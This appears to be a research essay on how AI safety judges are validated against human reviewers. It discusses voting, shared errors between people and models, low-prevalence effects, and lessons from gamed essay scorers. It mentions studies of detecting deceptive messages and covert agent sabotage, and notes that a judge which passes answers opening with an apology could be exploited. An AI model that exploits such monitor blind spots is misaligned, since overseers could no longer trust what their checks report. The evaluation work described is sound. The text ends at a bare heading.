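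About 10% of items met the test in most of the datasets, but the cut-off of 0.5 was low. An item scores 0.64 if two of three raters in one group call it unsafe and none of three in another group does. With a cut-off of 0.7, only about 3% of items qualify. Saakyan and colleagues call the 10% a false negative rate, but it is a share of all items, and it would be higher as a share of unsafe items. However, a panel that lacked only one group would miss only that group's items.

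A model also can't easily replace the missing reviewers. Four models predicted each group's verdicts, but on the only tested dataset that covered all four groups, they did not reliably beat a program that always answered "unsafe".

Local reviewers may also notice different facts. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), 15 Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam speakers in India evaluated answers from health chatbots. The model judges' scores were very stable but bunched together, while the speakers' scores varied more and were more sensitive to nuances of language, missing information and subtle factual differences.

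### When both labels are defensible

Sometimes a rule doesn't determine the answer, so one reviewer could reasonably give an output either label. Researchers call this rating indeterminacy. Suppose a rule forbids "dangerous medical advice", and a chatbot tells someone with mild chest pain to see a doctor tomorrow. Whether that breaks the rule depends on how much risk counts as dangerous. If the form offers only "safe" and "violation", a reviewer who finds both labels reasonable has to pick one, and the form doesn't record that the other also seemed reasonable.

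Forcing reviewers to label borderline outputs as either safe or violating can make the wrong judge look best. Suppose that of 100 outputs, 60 are clearly safe, 10 are clear violations and 30 are borderline. The reviewers label every clear case correctly and call all the borderline cases safe.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly safe outputs passed | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Clear violations flagged | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
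| Borderline outputs flagged | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Agreement with forced labels | 70% | 95% |
| Verdicts that reviewers consider defensible | 100% | 95% |

Judge B agrees with the reviewers much more often than Judge A does because it labels borderline cases as they do, but it misses half the clear violations. If the reviewers could tick every label they considered reasonable, they would accept all of Judge A's verdicts, and Judge B would have five errors, all of them missed violations.

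Allowing multiple labels lets a lazy reviewer tick both boxes every time, and then no judge can be wrong. Judge A also might not suit a live filter, since it would block 30 answers that reviewers were willing to accept. The team has to decide how to treat borderline outputs, and the simplest solution is to write that decision into the rule, for example by telling reviewers to flag any advice to delay care for chest pain. If nobody can write such a rule, a "could be either" option at least records the reviewers' doubt.

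### Is matching people as well as they match each other enough?

Researchers often treat the rate at which people agree with each other as the most that can be expected of a judge. If two reviewers agree on 85% of outputs, the researchers consider a judge good enough when it also agrees with reviewers on 85%.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) turns this idea into a statistical procedure. It leaves out each reviewer in turn and compares how well the judge and that reviewer match the others. The judge passes if it does better than at least half of the reviewers, after an allowance for its practical advantages. A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (2026), also works when different people label different items. It replaces one person on a panel with the judge and supports the replacement if the panel's agreement does not fall.

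These tests work well for deciding whether to use a judge instead of hiring one more reviewer of the same kind. If the judge represents the existing reviewers at least as well as the new reviewer would, the team loses little by using it. But the standard is relative to the reviewers, so it falls as they get worse. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators labelled borderline prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong, and the kappa between annotators was only 0.55. A judge could therefore meet the standard most easily on difficult cases, where its verdicts most need checking.

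When violations are rare, a judge that never flags anything can agree with human reviewers more often than they agree with each other. Imagine 1,000 outputs with ten violations. Two reviewers each catch six violations, including four that they both catch, and each raises four false alarms on different outputs. They disagree about 12 outputs, so their raw agreement is 98.8%. The judge that never flags anything disagrees with each reviewer about only ten outputs and reaches 99%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.39 between the reviewers and 0 for the judge. The choice of agreement statistic therefore matters a great deal in these tests. Sample size does too. *AltRA-Test* finds that about 100 items are often enough, but at 1% prevalence a random sample of 100 outputs contains one violation on average.

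A judge can agree with human raters more than they agree with each other and still fall well short of the agreement it could reach. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), a safety judge's ratings correlated 0.49 with individual clinicians' ratings, while two clinicians' ratings of the same item correlated only 0.41. If each clinician's rating is a shared opinion plus independent noise, the correlation between two clinicians is their reliability. A judge that captured the shared opinion perfectly would then correlate √0.41, or about 0.64, with each of them, well above the 0.49 observed. Even that judge would only have reproduced the clinicians' shared opinion, which could be wrong.

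Comparing a judge with several reviewers can also hide which of them it resembles. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), one person marked 161 pairs of prompts and responses as harmful, another marked 103, and the judge marked 163. The judge was closer to the first person than the two people were to each other, and the paper concludes that the judge agreed with humans well enough to label a corpus of 41,944 pairs. But if the second person was right, at most 103 of the judge's 163 flags were correct, so its precision was at most 63%. A team would need to know why the two people differed before using the judge's count of harmful responses.

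### One reviewer against the majority

Many studies settle such differences by majority vote. Suppose a chatbot tells someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, that ibuprofen is fine for back pain. The combination can cause serious bleeding. A pharmacist on the panel flags the answer, but two colleagues who don't know about the interaction call it safe, so the reference label becomes "safe" even though the pharmacist was right.

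Whether voting helps depends on how likely each reviewer is to catch the violation. If each of three reviewers catches it with probability q, and their errors are independent, the majority catches it with probability 3q² − 2q³. For an obvious threat with q = 0.9, voting raises the chance to 97%. For a hazard that needs specialist knowledge, with q = 0.3, voting lowers it to 22%, and a panel of five would lower it to 16%.

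The next table applies this to 10,000 outputs with 100 violations of the difficult kind, assuming that each reviewer also wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs.

| Rule for the reference label | Violations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer's verdict | 30 | 198 |
| Majority of three | 22 | 12 |
| Any of three | 66 | 582 |

The majority's labels look accurate because they contain few false alarms. But a perfect judge, which would flag exactly the 100 violations, would match only 22 of the majority's 34 flags. Measured against these labels, its sensitivity would be 65% and its precision 22%. Accepting any reviewer's flag would recover many of the missed violations, but far more of the flags would be false alarms than real violations. A team could instead have a specialist recheck outputs flagged by only one reviewer, about 615 in this case. That still wouldn't catch violations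 that every reviewer misses.

Defenders of voting can reply that the lone reviewer often hasn't noticed anything the others missed. Some disagreements are about values, and no missed fact would show who is right. The raters who disagreed about the post attacking the Catholic Church could all read it equally well. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested chatbots in conversations about adolescent mental health. Clinicians who worked on it concluded that the "ground truth of clinical safety" can be quite subjective, and they struggled to agree on how to balance different approaches to safety. In such cases a vote is a way to make a decision, so outvoting someone is not a measurement error.

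The reply is right about some cases, but it doesn't justify treating the result as ground truth. If the decision is about values, a judge's agreement with it shows that the judge applies the voters' standard, and a different panel could legitimately set another. Averaging can even produce a standard that nobody holds. If one psychiatrist gives a response 4 because it refers the user to a professional, and another gives it 2 because it never mentions being an AI, the mean of 3 represents neither view. Jafari and colleagues therefore recommend preserving experts' disagreements instead of averaging them. For a safety judge, that would mean reporting misses and false alarms separately for each reviewer or group.

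The reply also covers fewer cases than it may seem to. Whether ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin is a question of fact, so a pharmacist's verdict deserves more weight than those of two uninformed raters who disagree. Even disagreements that look philosophical can involve factual claims. One of the three psychiatrists marked down cold, generic responses, reasoning that a person in distress would close the chat and not try again. Researchers could test that prediction by tracking what users do next. If it proved correct, it would show that the other psychiatrists had underestimated the risk of responses they accepted as safe.

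## What if people and the judge miss the same violations?

When the judge and its reviewers miss the same violation, the miss counts as agreement and gives nobody a reason to check again. A judge that copies its reviewers' mistakes can therefore agree with them more often than a judge that makes no mistakes.

### One hundred violations

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 outputs are violations, and that the reviewers catch 60 of them and miss 40. For simplicity, this example assumes that neither the reviewers nor the judge flags any harmless outputs. The table compares four possible judges.

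| Violations the judge catches | True sensitivity | Apparent sensitivity | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 60 as the reviewers | 60% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| All 100 | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 0.75 |
| 60, independently of the reviewers | 60% | 60% | 99.5% | 0.60 |
| The 40 the reviewers missed, and 20 others | 60% | 33% | 99.2% | 0.33 |

The judge that copies the reviewers has a perfect score on every measure of agreement but misses 40 violations. The perfect judge comes second on raw agreement and kappa because it flags those 40 violations, which the reviewers called safe. The comparison counts these correct flags as false alarms and puts the perfect judge's precision at 60%. A developer who adjusted this judge to raise its agreement would teach it to miss those violations.

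The judge in the last row has the lowest scores, but of the three judges that catch 60 violations, it would help these reviewers most, because together they would catch all 100. The copy would catch no violations that the reviewers miss.

In practice, correct flags sometimes count as errors. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper by the developers of a safety classifier, examines some of the classifier's apparent mistakes on five benchmarks and attributes a substantial share to ambiguous or arguably wrong labels. The developers do have an interest in reading their own classifier's errors generously.

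### The covariance formula

The example follows a general rule. Among the violations, the covariance of the two raters' detections is the share that both catch, minus the share that both would catch if their detections were unrelated:

covariance = share caught by both − (judge's sensitivity × reviewers' sensitivity).

If there are no false alarms, everything the reviewers flag is a violation. Apparent sensitivity is then the share caught by both, divided by the reviewers' sensitivity, which gives

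apparent sensitivity = true sensitivity + covariance / reviewers' sensitivity.

For the judge that copies the reviewers, the covariance is 0.60 − 0.36 = 0.24. Dividing by the reviewers' sensitivity of 0.60 gives 0.40, so the judge's apparent sensitivity is 100% when its true sensitivity is 60%. For the independent judge, the covariance is zero and the apparent sensitivity is correct. For the judge that specialises in what the reviewers miss, the covariance is 0.20 − 0.36 = −0.16, and the apparent sensitivity is 27 points too low.

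Most studies report a correlation, which is the covariance rescaled so that 1 means identical errors and 0 means unrelated ones. If the judge and the reviewers have the same sensitivity s, and their misses have a correlation of φ, the formula becomes

apparent sensitivity = s + φ × (1 − s).

With a sensitivity of 60% and a correlation of 0.5, the judge would appear to catch 80% of violations.

Reviewers' false alarms can instead make apparent sensitivity too low. If reviewers also wrongly flagged 1% of the 9,900 harmless outputs, they would add 99 wrong flags to their 60 correct ones. A perfect judge would match only 60 of those 159 flags, for an apparent sensitivity of 38%. A judge that copied both the false alarms and the misses would still score 100%, which is too high.

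### Why two sets of verdicts can't reveal the overlap

Suppose the judge and the reviewers flag the same 60 of 10,000 outputs and no others. There may be exactly 60 violations, all caught; 100, with 40 missed by both; or 1,000, with 940 missed by both. The verdicts would be identical in each case, so they can't be used to calculate how many violations both missed.

A two-by-two table of verdicts doesn't contain enough information to determine all the unknowns. Its four counts must add up to the total, so only three are independent, but there are seven unknowns: the prevalence of violations, each rater's sensitivity and specificity, and the covariances of the two raters' verdicts on violations and on harmless outputs.

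Statisticians usually handle this by assuming conditional independence, meaning that once we know whether an output is a violation, one rater's verdict doesn't help predict the other's. If there are also no false alarms, the estimated total number of violations is the number of judge flags times the number of reviewer flags, divided by the number of flags they share. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way from two rounds of trapping. For the independent judge in the example, this gives the correct total, 60 × 60 / 36 = 100. For the copy, it gives 60 × 60 / 60 = 60, because the estimate leaves out the 40 shared misses.

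More elaborate methods also assume that raters err independently of one another. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate the true labels and several raters' error rates together. Three raters produce seven independent numbers, which are just enough to estimate one prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities, but not the covariances between the raters' errors. In 1980 Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that two medical tests are enough if researchers apply them to two populations with different prevalences and each test has the same error rates in both. Pamela Vacek showed in 1985 that when two tests tend to make the same errors, methods of this kind underestimate how often each test is wrong.

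Using the Hui–Walter design with ordinary traffic as one population and deliberate attacks as the other would not expose the copy. The copy and the reviewers would agree on every output in both populations, so the method would estimate that neither makes errors.

Adding more model judges doesn't solve the problem either. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) considers a panel of models whose errors may depend on one another in any way. It shows that, without outside information, the panel's verdicts are consistent with any prevalence of violations from 0% to 100%. This is because the verdicts might have the same distribution for violations as for harmless items, in which case they carry no information about which is which. Even assuming that violations attract at least as many flags as harmless items does not rule this out.

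Outside evidence about the judge's error rates narrows the range. Chen and colleagues prove that if a judge's sensitivity is at least a and its specificity is at least b, then

(flag rate + b − 1) / b ≤ prevalence ≤ flag rate / a,

with the limits cut off at 0 and 1. A judge that flags 0.6% of outputs and is known to catch at least half of violations implies a prevalence of at most 1.2%. If all we know is that it catches at least a tenth, prevalence could be as high as 6%. The lower limit is fragile when violations are rare. With a specificity of at least 99.9% it is about 0.5%, but with 99% it is zero, because false alarms could account for every flag.

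Knowing each rater's accuracy is not enough to combine their verdicts safely. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) constructs a case with three raters whose individual error rates are all known. A method that assumes the raters are independent gives the wrong label a probability close to 1, because it counts their correlated votes as separate pieces of evidence.

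Asking for more reviews can have the same result. Suppose reviewers approve a correct label 90% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time, and a label has a 50% chance of being correct before review. One approval raises that probability to 75%. If the reviews are independent, five approvals raise it to 99.6%. But if all five reviewers make the same mistakes, the last four approvals add nothing and the probability stays at 75%. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a method that assumes independence can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label when a shared bias persists. It recommends switching to a different kind of check, such as asking for a new label from scratch or sending the item to an arbitrator.

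*LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge with two possible scores can rank models correctly even when there are no correct labels and its accuracy is unknown, provided that it is better than chance and has the same error rates for every model. With three or more possible scores, this is no longer guaranteed. A benchmark that only ranks models may therefore still rank them correctly when people and the judge miss the same violations, if those misses affect every model equally.

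### Why the misses might overlap

The most direct cause is training the judge on human labels, which turns each violation the reviewers missed into an example of a safe output. Holding back part of the labelled data for testing doesn't reveal the problem, because the same reviewers labelled that part and made the same kinds of mistake.

Missing context can mislead both a human reviewer and a judge, even if neither copies the other. An agent that emails a customer list to an outside address may be leaking data or sending it to the company's own accountant. A reviewer and a judge who see only the transcript can't tell which, but they can still agree if both follow the same rule for doubtful cases. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), two annotators could not classify some cases without contextual information, so they labelled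 them non-harmful. A judge that also treats doubtful cases as safe will match those labels whether or not they are right.

Persuasive or disguised wording can also fool both people and models, but perhaps not to the same degree. Among prompts that the original dataset had marked safe, the annotators in *Paved with True Intents* judged 18.7% of the adversarial ones harmful, compared with 7.0% of the ordinary ones. The paper suggests that disguise hides harmful intent from automated labellers more than from people. These were prompts that a strong classifier had got wrong, so the percentages don't apply to prompts in general.

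The reviewer and the judge may or may not have the same gaps in expertise. If neither recognises a step in a chemical synthesis, both will pass it. But a model may well be better at chemistry than a reviewer hired to label text, in which case only the reviewer misses the step.

Misses also overlap because some violations are harder to spot. Suppose half the violations are obvious, and the judge and the reviewers each catch 95% of them. The other half are subtle, and each catches 25%. Within each half, their detections are independent. Each catches 60% overall, and both catch 48.25%. Measured against the reviewers' labels, the judge's sensitivity therefore appears to be 0.4825 / 0.60, or about 80%, instead of 60%. The correlation between their misses is 0.51. Reporting the two halves separately would remove the distortion in this example, but a team would first need a way to recognise the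 subtle violations.

A careless study design can add to the overlap in errors by showing reviewers the model's answer. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions relevant to AI oversight, either alone or with one of two kinds of model assistance. The model either offered up to three candidate answers with reasons, or split the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about. On questions the model got wrong on its own, groups of three people were right about 36% of the time without help, but only 21% or 22% of the time with it.

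Overall human accuracy hardly changed because assistance also made people more likely to be right where the model was right. It fell from 62.5% to 61.7% with the first method and rose to 64.5% with the second. Average accuracy alone would have hidden the loss. The records don't show that Shi and colleagues assigned people to the conditions at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the loss.

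In an earlier study of fact-checking, *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) also found that people relied too heavily on an assistant that displayed its label, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. In a validation study, it is safest to collect human labels before anyone sees the judge's verdict.

### When violations are rare, do people stop noticing them?

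Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A 2013 study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe found the same effect in radiologists, who missed about 30% of cancers that the researchers had slipped into their ordinary screening work, but only 12% when they read the same cases in a session where half the patients had cancer.

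There is less evidence about text. In 2018, Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock tested people on an email task in which attacks made up 20%, 5% or 1% of the messages, and people became worse at recognising attacks as they became rarer. But in another 2018 study, by David Levari and colleagues, people judged a series of research proposals, and as clearly unethical proposals became rarer, they began to reject ambiguous ones they would previously have accepted. Rarity may therefore make reviewers overlook violations they have to search for, while making them stricter about borderline cases they have already noticed.

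Neither experiment involved people labelling AI outputs, so the size of the effect on safety reviewers is uncertain. If it is similar to the effect on radiologists, reviewers will catch a larger share of violations in a sample that contains many of them than in routine review.

Reviewers may miss more violations after reading hundreds of harmless outputs, but the judge won't necessarily miss the same ones. A language model that receives each output in a separate request isn't affected by the outputs that came before. A good judge would then look worse than it is, because it would flag violations the reviewers missed. However, a classifier trained on labels from routine review could learn to repeat the reviewers' misses if they tend to fall on particular kinds of violation.

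### Models share errors with other models

There is far more evidence about errors that models share with each other than about errors they share with people. The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

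Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used some of the models as judges, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer.

Shared errors reduce the value of a panel of judges. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel carries roughly as much information as

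k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was right only 90.9% of the time.

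Kohli used disagreement among human annotators to group the items by difficulty, and found that difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters. But human disagreement may be a poor measure of what models find difficult. Also, an answer counted as correct if it matched the majority verdict of 100 annotators, so an "error" here means disagreeing with that majority.

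The pattern also appears in safety data. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 300 pairs of responses from a safety dataset. On average, the judges' choices matched the dataset's labels 71% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. Their majority vote matched the labels 68% of the time, slightly worse than the average judge. By the formula, the three are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

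Real-world outcomes are a reference that doesn't depend on anyone's labels. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range among human forecasters.

Judges with different designs can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language-model judges with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no reasoning. On the errors in which one decision model, Jev, was most confident, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched Jev's answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

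These errors were measured against human labels, and the raters were unanimous on few of the items. If a label is wrong, every judge that gets the item right appears to make the same mistake, as the perfect judge did in the example of 100 violations. Wrong labels could therefore explain part of the overlap. The judges and the raters may also have applied different standards. Jev and all the language models gave lower scores than the raters on six of the seven panels that used graded scales.

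Judges' errors may not be independent even when each judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used two model judges to score answers to riddles from 62 communities. Both reached that level of agreement, yet they shared about two-thirds of their errors.

### Do people and models share errors?

To find out whether people and models miss the same violations, researchers need the two groups to judge the same items independently, and they need correct answers from another source. Few studies meet these conditions, and even fewer are about safety.

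In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 people and four models whether pictures of damaged goods, receipts and similar evidence were real or AI-generated. The researchers knew the right answers because they had collected the 200 real photographs and generated the 1,200 fakes themselves. Whether people were right about an image correlated at only 0.26 to 0.34 with whether a model was right, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between models.

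The models never called a real photograph fake, but they caught an average of only 5.9% of the fakes from one of the hardest image generators. People were right about half the time on the same generator's images, no better than guessing. A low correlation therefore doesn't mean that either group will reliably catch what the other misses.

Shi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on safety. They collected 3,957 questions from eight datasets, with reference answers from experts or curated answer keys, and used the most common answer among three people as the human verdict. Without assistance, people were right on 62.5% of questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22% of questions, whereas independent errors would overlap on 13%. The correlation between errors was 0.41 across the human–model pairs and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash.

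The overlap varied greatly between tasks. These figures follow from the published accuracies on three of the datasets:

| Task | People wrong | Sonnet wrong | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should a household robot refuse this task? | 15% | 22% | 12% | 3% | 0.56 |
| Is the assistant's last message deceptive? | 53% | 53% | 39% | 28% | 0.41 |
| Is this agent secretly sabotaging its task? | 39% | 31% | 15% | 12% | 0.13 |

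The robot tasks come closest to the copying judge. Among tasks with fully specified steps, people accepted about 10% of the unsafe ones, and Sonnet correctly refused only two of those. People correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted. If a developer had used the human verdicts as reference labels, nearly all the violations that people missed would have counted as correct passes for Sonnet. In 39 cases where people correctly refused an unsafe task, Sonnet accepted it in all five attempts, so running the model repeatedly would not have exposed those misses.

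On a set of conversations about insider trading, Sonnet recognised every deceptive message that people did, plus four that they missed. Scoring Sonnet against human labels would have counted those four as false alarms. Sonnet also wrongly flagged 31 honest messages that people classified correctly, so a developer who read every disagreement would have found mostly real false alarms and might easily have dismissed the four correct flags too.

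These correlations have several limitations. They combine missed violations with false alarms, but the covariance formula includes only misses. The sabotage set has only 106 transcripts. The reviewers were paid online workers, and specialists might make different mistakes. Shi and colleagues also left out tasks that models had nearly mastered, so the results apply to questions that are hard for models. They required reference answers to be at least 90% accurate, so some may be wrong. If people and Sonnet are both right on an item where the reference answer is wrong, the item appears in the table as a shared error. This could account for much of the overlap on the robot tasks, where both were "wrong" on 12% of items.

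If the correlations do apply to missed violations, and the judge and reviewers each catch 60% of violations, the overall correlation of 0.41 would raise the judge's apparent sensitivity from 60% to 76%. The correlation on the sabotage transcripts would raise it to only 65%, and the one on the robot tasks to 83%. Because the overlap varies so much with the kind of violation, a developer can't take a single correction from these results. Agreement with people who worked independently is still better evidence than agreement with a second model. People were less accurate than Gemini overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

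## Can a judge match people by responding to the wrong features?

A judge can agree with reviewers because it responds to a feature that usually accompanies a violation, such as a violent topic or the lack of an apology. It will then make mistakes wherever that feature is misleading. Unlike shared misses, this can happen even when the reviewers have labelled every output correctly. People who build and study automated essay scorers have argued about the same problem for decades, and their guidance no longer accepts agreement with human graders as sufficient evidence.

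### A scorer that counts words

In 1966 Ellis Page, who created the first automated essay scorer, reported that its grades were indistinguishable from those of human graders. Several commercial systems followed in the 1990s, including e-rater, which the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a US testing organisation, has used since 1999. Developers built such systems using a few hundred essays on one topic that people had already graded. They looked for measurable features that predicted the grades and combined the most useful ones in a statistical formula. Page used the word "trins" (intrinsic variables) for the qualities that graders care about, such as fluency, and "proxes" (approximations) for the measurable features that stand in for them. Developers chose proxes that predicted grades, even if they had little to do with good writing.

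Developers usually defended automated essay scorers by showing that a machine and a person agreed about as often as two people did. In *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, Attali and Burstein (2006) thought this was not enough, although they worked at ETS and were presenting a new version of e-rater. They cited a common finding that a scorer that considers only essay length agrees with graders almost as well as graders agree with each other. "Clearly, such a system is not valid," they wrote. It would give an essay the same grade if somebody shuffled its words.

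In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Perelman compared how well essay length predicted grades under different time limits. The figures come from College Board reports, other researchers' studies and Perelman's own data from MIT. The last column shows the share of variation in grades that length explains, which is the square of the correlation between the two.

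| Task | Variation in grades that length explains | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 25-minute essay | 40–60% | 0.63–0.77 |
| One-hour essay | about 20% | about 0.45 |
| 72-hour essay | 10% or less | 0.32 or less |
| Untimed coursework of up to 1,250 words | 1.7% | 0.13 |

The first row shows how a word counter can appear as good as a human grader. If length and a second grader's scores each have a correlation of 0.7 with the first grader's scores, the word counter matches the first grader as well as the second grader does.

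Graders could be judging quality alone and their grades would still rise with length, because good writers may get more written in 25 minutes. The figures also don't show how much of the decline is due to the extra time, because the students and topics differed too, and coursework tends to have a word limit, which leaves less variation in length. Whatever the cause, a word counter would match graders well on 25-minute essays and be nearly useless on coursework, and a school that validated it only on the short essays would not discover this.

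### Essays written to fool the scorer

A score can be useful even if it is based on the wrong feature, as long as that feature continues to correlate with quality. But students who learn that long essays get high grades can start padding them, which weakens the link between length and quality.

In *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), experts in writing, linguistics, testing and software wrote essays that they thought an early version of e-rater would score too high or too low. Human readers then scored the same essays. According to a summary from NCTE, a US association of English teachers, two readers were within one point of each other 92% of the time, but e-rater and a reader were that close only 65% of the time. When e-rater was wrong, its score was more often too high than too low. It gave the top score of 6 to some essays that readers scored very low, including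 essays that repeated whole paragraphs or used key phrases from the question.

We can infer little about ordinary candidates from the 65% figure, because they mostly try to write well. The experiment produced essays in which the features that e-rater rewarded no longer accompanied good writing. Such cases are rare in ordinary essays, so agreement with human raters on ordinary essays could not have exposed the weakness.

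*Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014) reports that after the experiment, ETS changed e-rater to flag essays with this kind of repetition and send them to human raters. Critics still found other ways to fool it. Perelman's *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* describes a program that writes incoherent essays full of the features that scorers reward. Its essays got high scores from several systems. In 2018 ETS researchers reported a way to flag those essays too. Each fix dealt with a known trick, so a candidate with a new one could still get a high score.

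### What testing experts asked for instead

In 1998 Randy Bennett and Isaac Bejar urged developers not to treat human ratings as the criterion for judging an automated scorer. They argued that graders are highly fallible, so a developer who adjusts a scorer to match them may make it worse.

Some researchers tried to control which features a scorer used. Ben-Simon and Bennett (2007), in *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, compared a purely empirical fit to human scores with a "substantively driven" method. Attali and Burstein gave the new e-rater a small set of features with recognisable meanings, including organisation and development, and designed them to be fairly independent of length.

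But a feature may not measure what its name suggests. In e-rater, "development" was the average length of an essay's sections, such as its main points and supporting ideas. Perelman reports that two ETS researchers later found organisation and development so closely related to word count that they could replace both with length.

Official guidance is now to use several kinds of evidence. Joanna Williamson reviewed this guidance for Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, in *Principles of AI use in marking* (2026). Williamson writes that research and industry guidance both emphasise that "agreement with human marks alone is insufficient" to establish validity. Ofqual does not allow exam boards to use AI as the sole marker.

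One framework in the review, proposed in 2012 by David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer, covers five areas, including agreement with human scores. The other four are how well the scorer's features fit what the test is supposed to measure, how the scores relate to independent measures of the same skill, whether they hold up across different tasks, and what happens when people use them. Under the framework, developers should also repeat many of the checks for different groups of students, because a good average can hide poor results for one group.

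David Williamson later distinguished four claims that a developer might make about automated scores:

- They predict the score that a human grader would have given.
- They complement human scores, because the machine assesses some aspects of writing better than people do and other aspects worse.
- They replicate human grading, including its faults.
- They improve on human grading.

A developer whose only evidence is agreement can claim only that the judge predicts human scores. Even a program that counts words could do that, because the claim doesn't cover how the scores are produced. Safety researchers who use agreement to argue that a judge can replace human reviewers are often making a stronger claim, that it replicates their judgment. A judge that only predicts careful reviewers' verdicts on a particular sample might miss violations that lack the usual clues, which a judge that replicated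 those reviewers would still catch.

Two scorers with the same agreement rate can also make very different errors. According to ETS's 2022 guidelines, disagreements between two people reflect individual quirks, whereas disagreements between a person and a machine may also include systematic differences. Suppose a human reviewer misses one violation in ten through inattention. A colleague who reads the same outputs will probably catch most of those. If an automated judge misses one in ten because it passes every answer that begins with an apology, it will miss the same ones each time it runs, and anyone who discovers the pattern can exploit it.

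David Williamson and colleagues thought that students would very probably change how they write once they knew a machine would score them, and that researchers had largely ignored this. A scorer's agreement with human graders on essays written before the change could therefore be a misleading guide to its performance afterwards. AI developers create a similar situation when they train a model to satisfy a judge, because training rewards whatever the judge responds to.

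### Human graders are inconsistent too

Supporters of automated scoring reasonably reply that if graders are inconsistent, a machine that differs from them may be better, so it would be unfair to hold the difference against it. Attali and Burstein tested this by comparing scores on essays the same students wrote on different topics. The e-rater scores were significantly more consistent across essays than the human scores. After a correction for random error, the two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated.

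The reply is right that a disagreement does not show which side made the mistake. But greater consistency does not prove validity. A word counter's scores would also be fairly consistent, because students who write a lot on one topic probably write a lot on the next. A near-perfect corrected correlation does not rule out scoring by length either, because graders' scores may also rise with length.

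The reply also weakens the evidence for automated scoring, because if graders are too unreliable for their disagreement to count against a machine, their agreement can't count for much in its favour. ETS wrote in 2013 that little published research explains how graders think, and that this gap could undermine confidence in scores from machines designed to imitate them.

Anyone who claims that a machine is better than people therefore needs a measure that doesn't depend on either. In 2006, Attali and Burstein could find only two studies that had compared essay scores with other evidence of writing ability. In one, the machine's scores correlated about as strongly as human scores with teachers' judgements and a multiple-choice writing test. In the other, e-rater's scores correlated somewhat less strongly than human scores with evidence of students' writing outside the test. Neither result supports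 the claim that the machines were better, although both studies are more than twenty years old.

Modern language models are far more capable than the early e-rater, but they don't solve the problem. Joanna Williamson cites a 2023 comparison in which scorers based on BERT, an early language model, were more easily fooled than an older system by shuffled words, essays on the wrong topic and fluent nonsense. Current judges would probably do much better on shuffled words, but their developers have less control over which features the judges use because nobody selects the features by hand.

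### Apologies and safety judges

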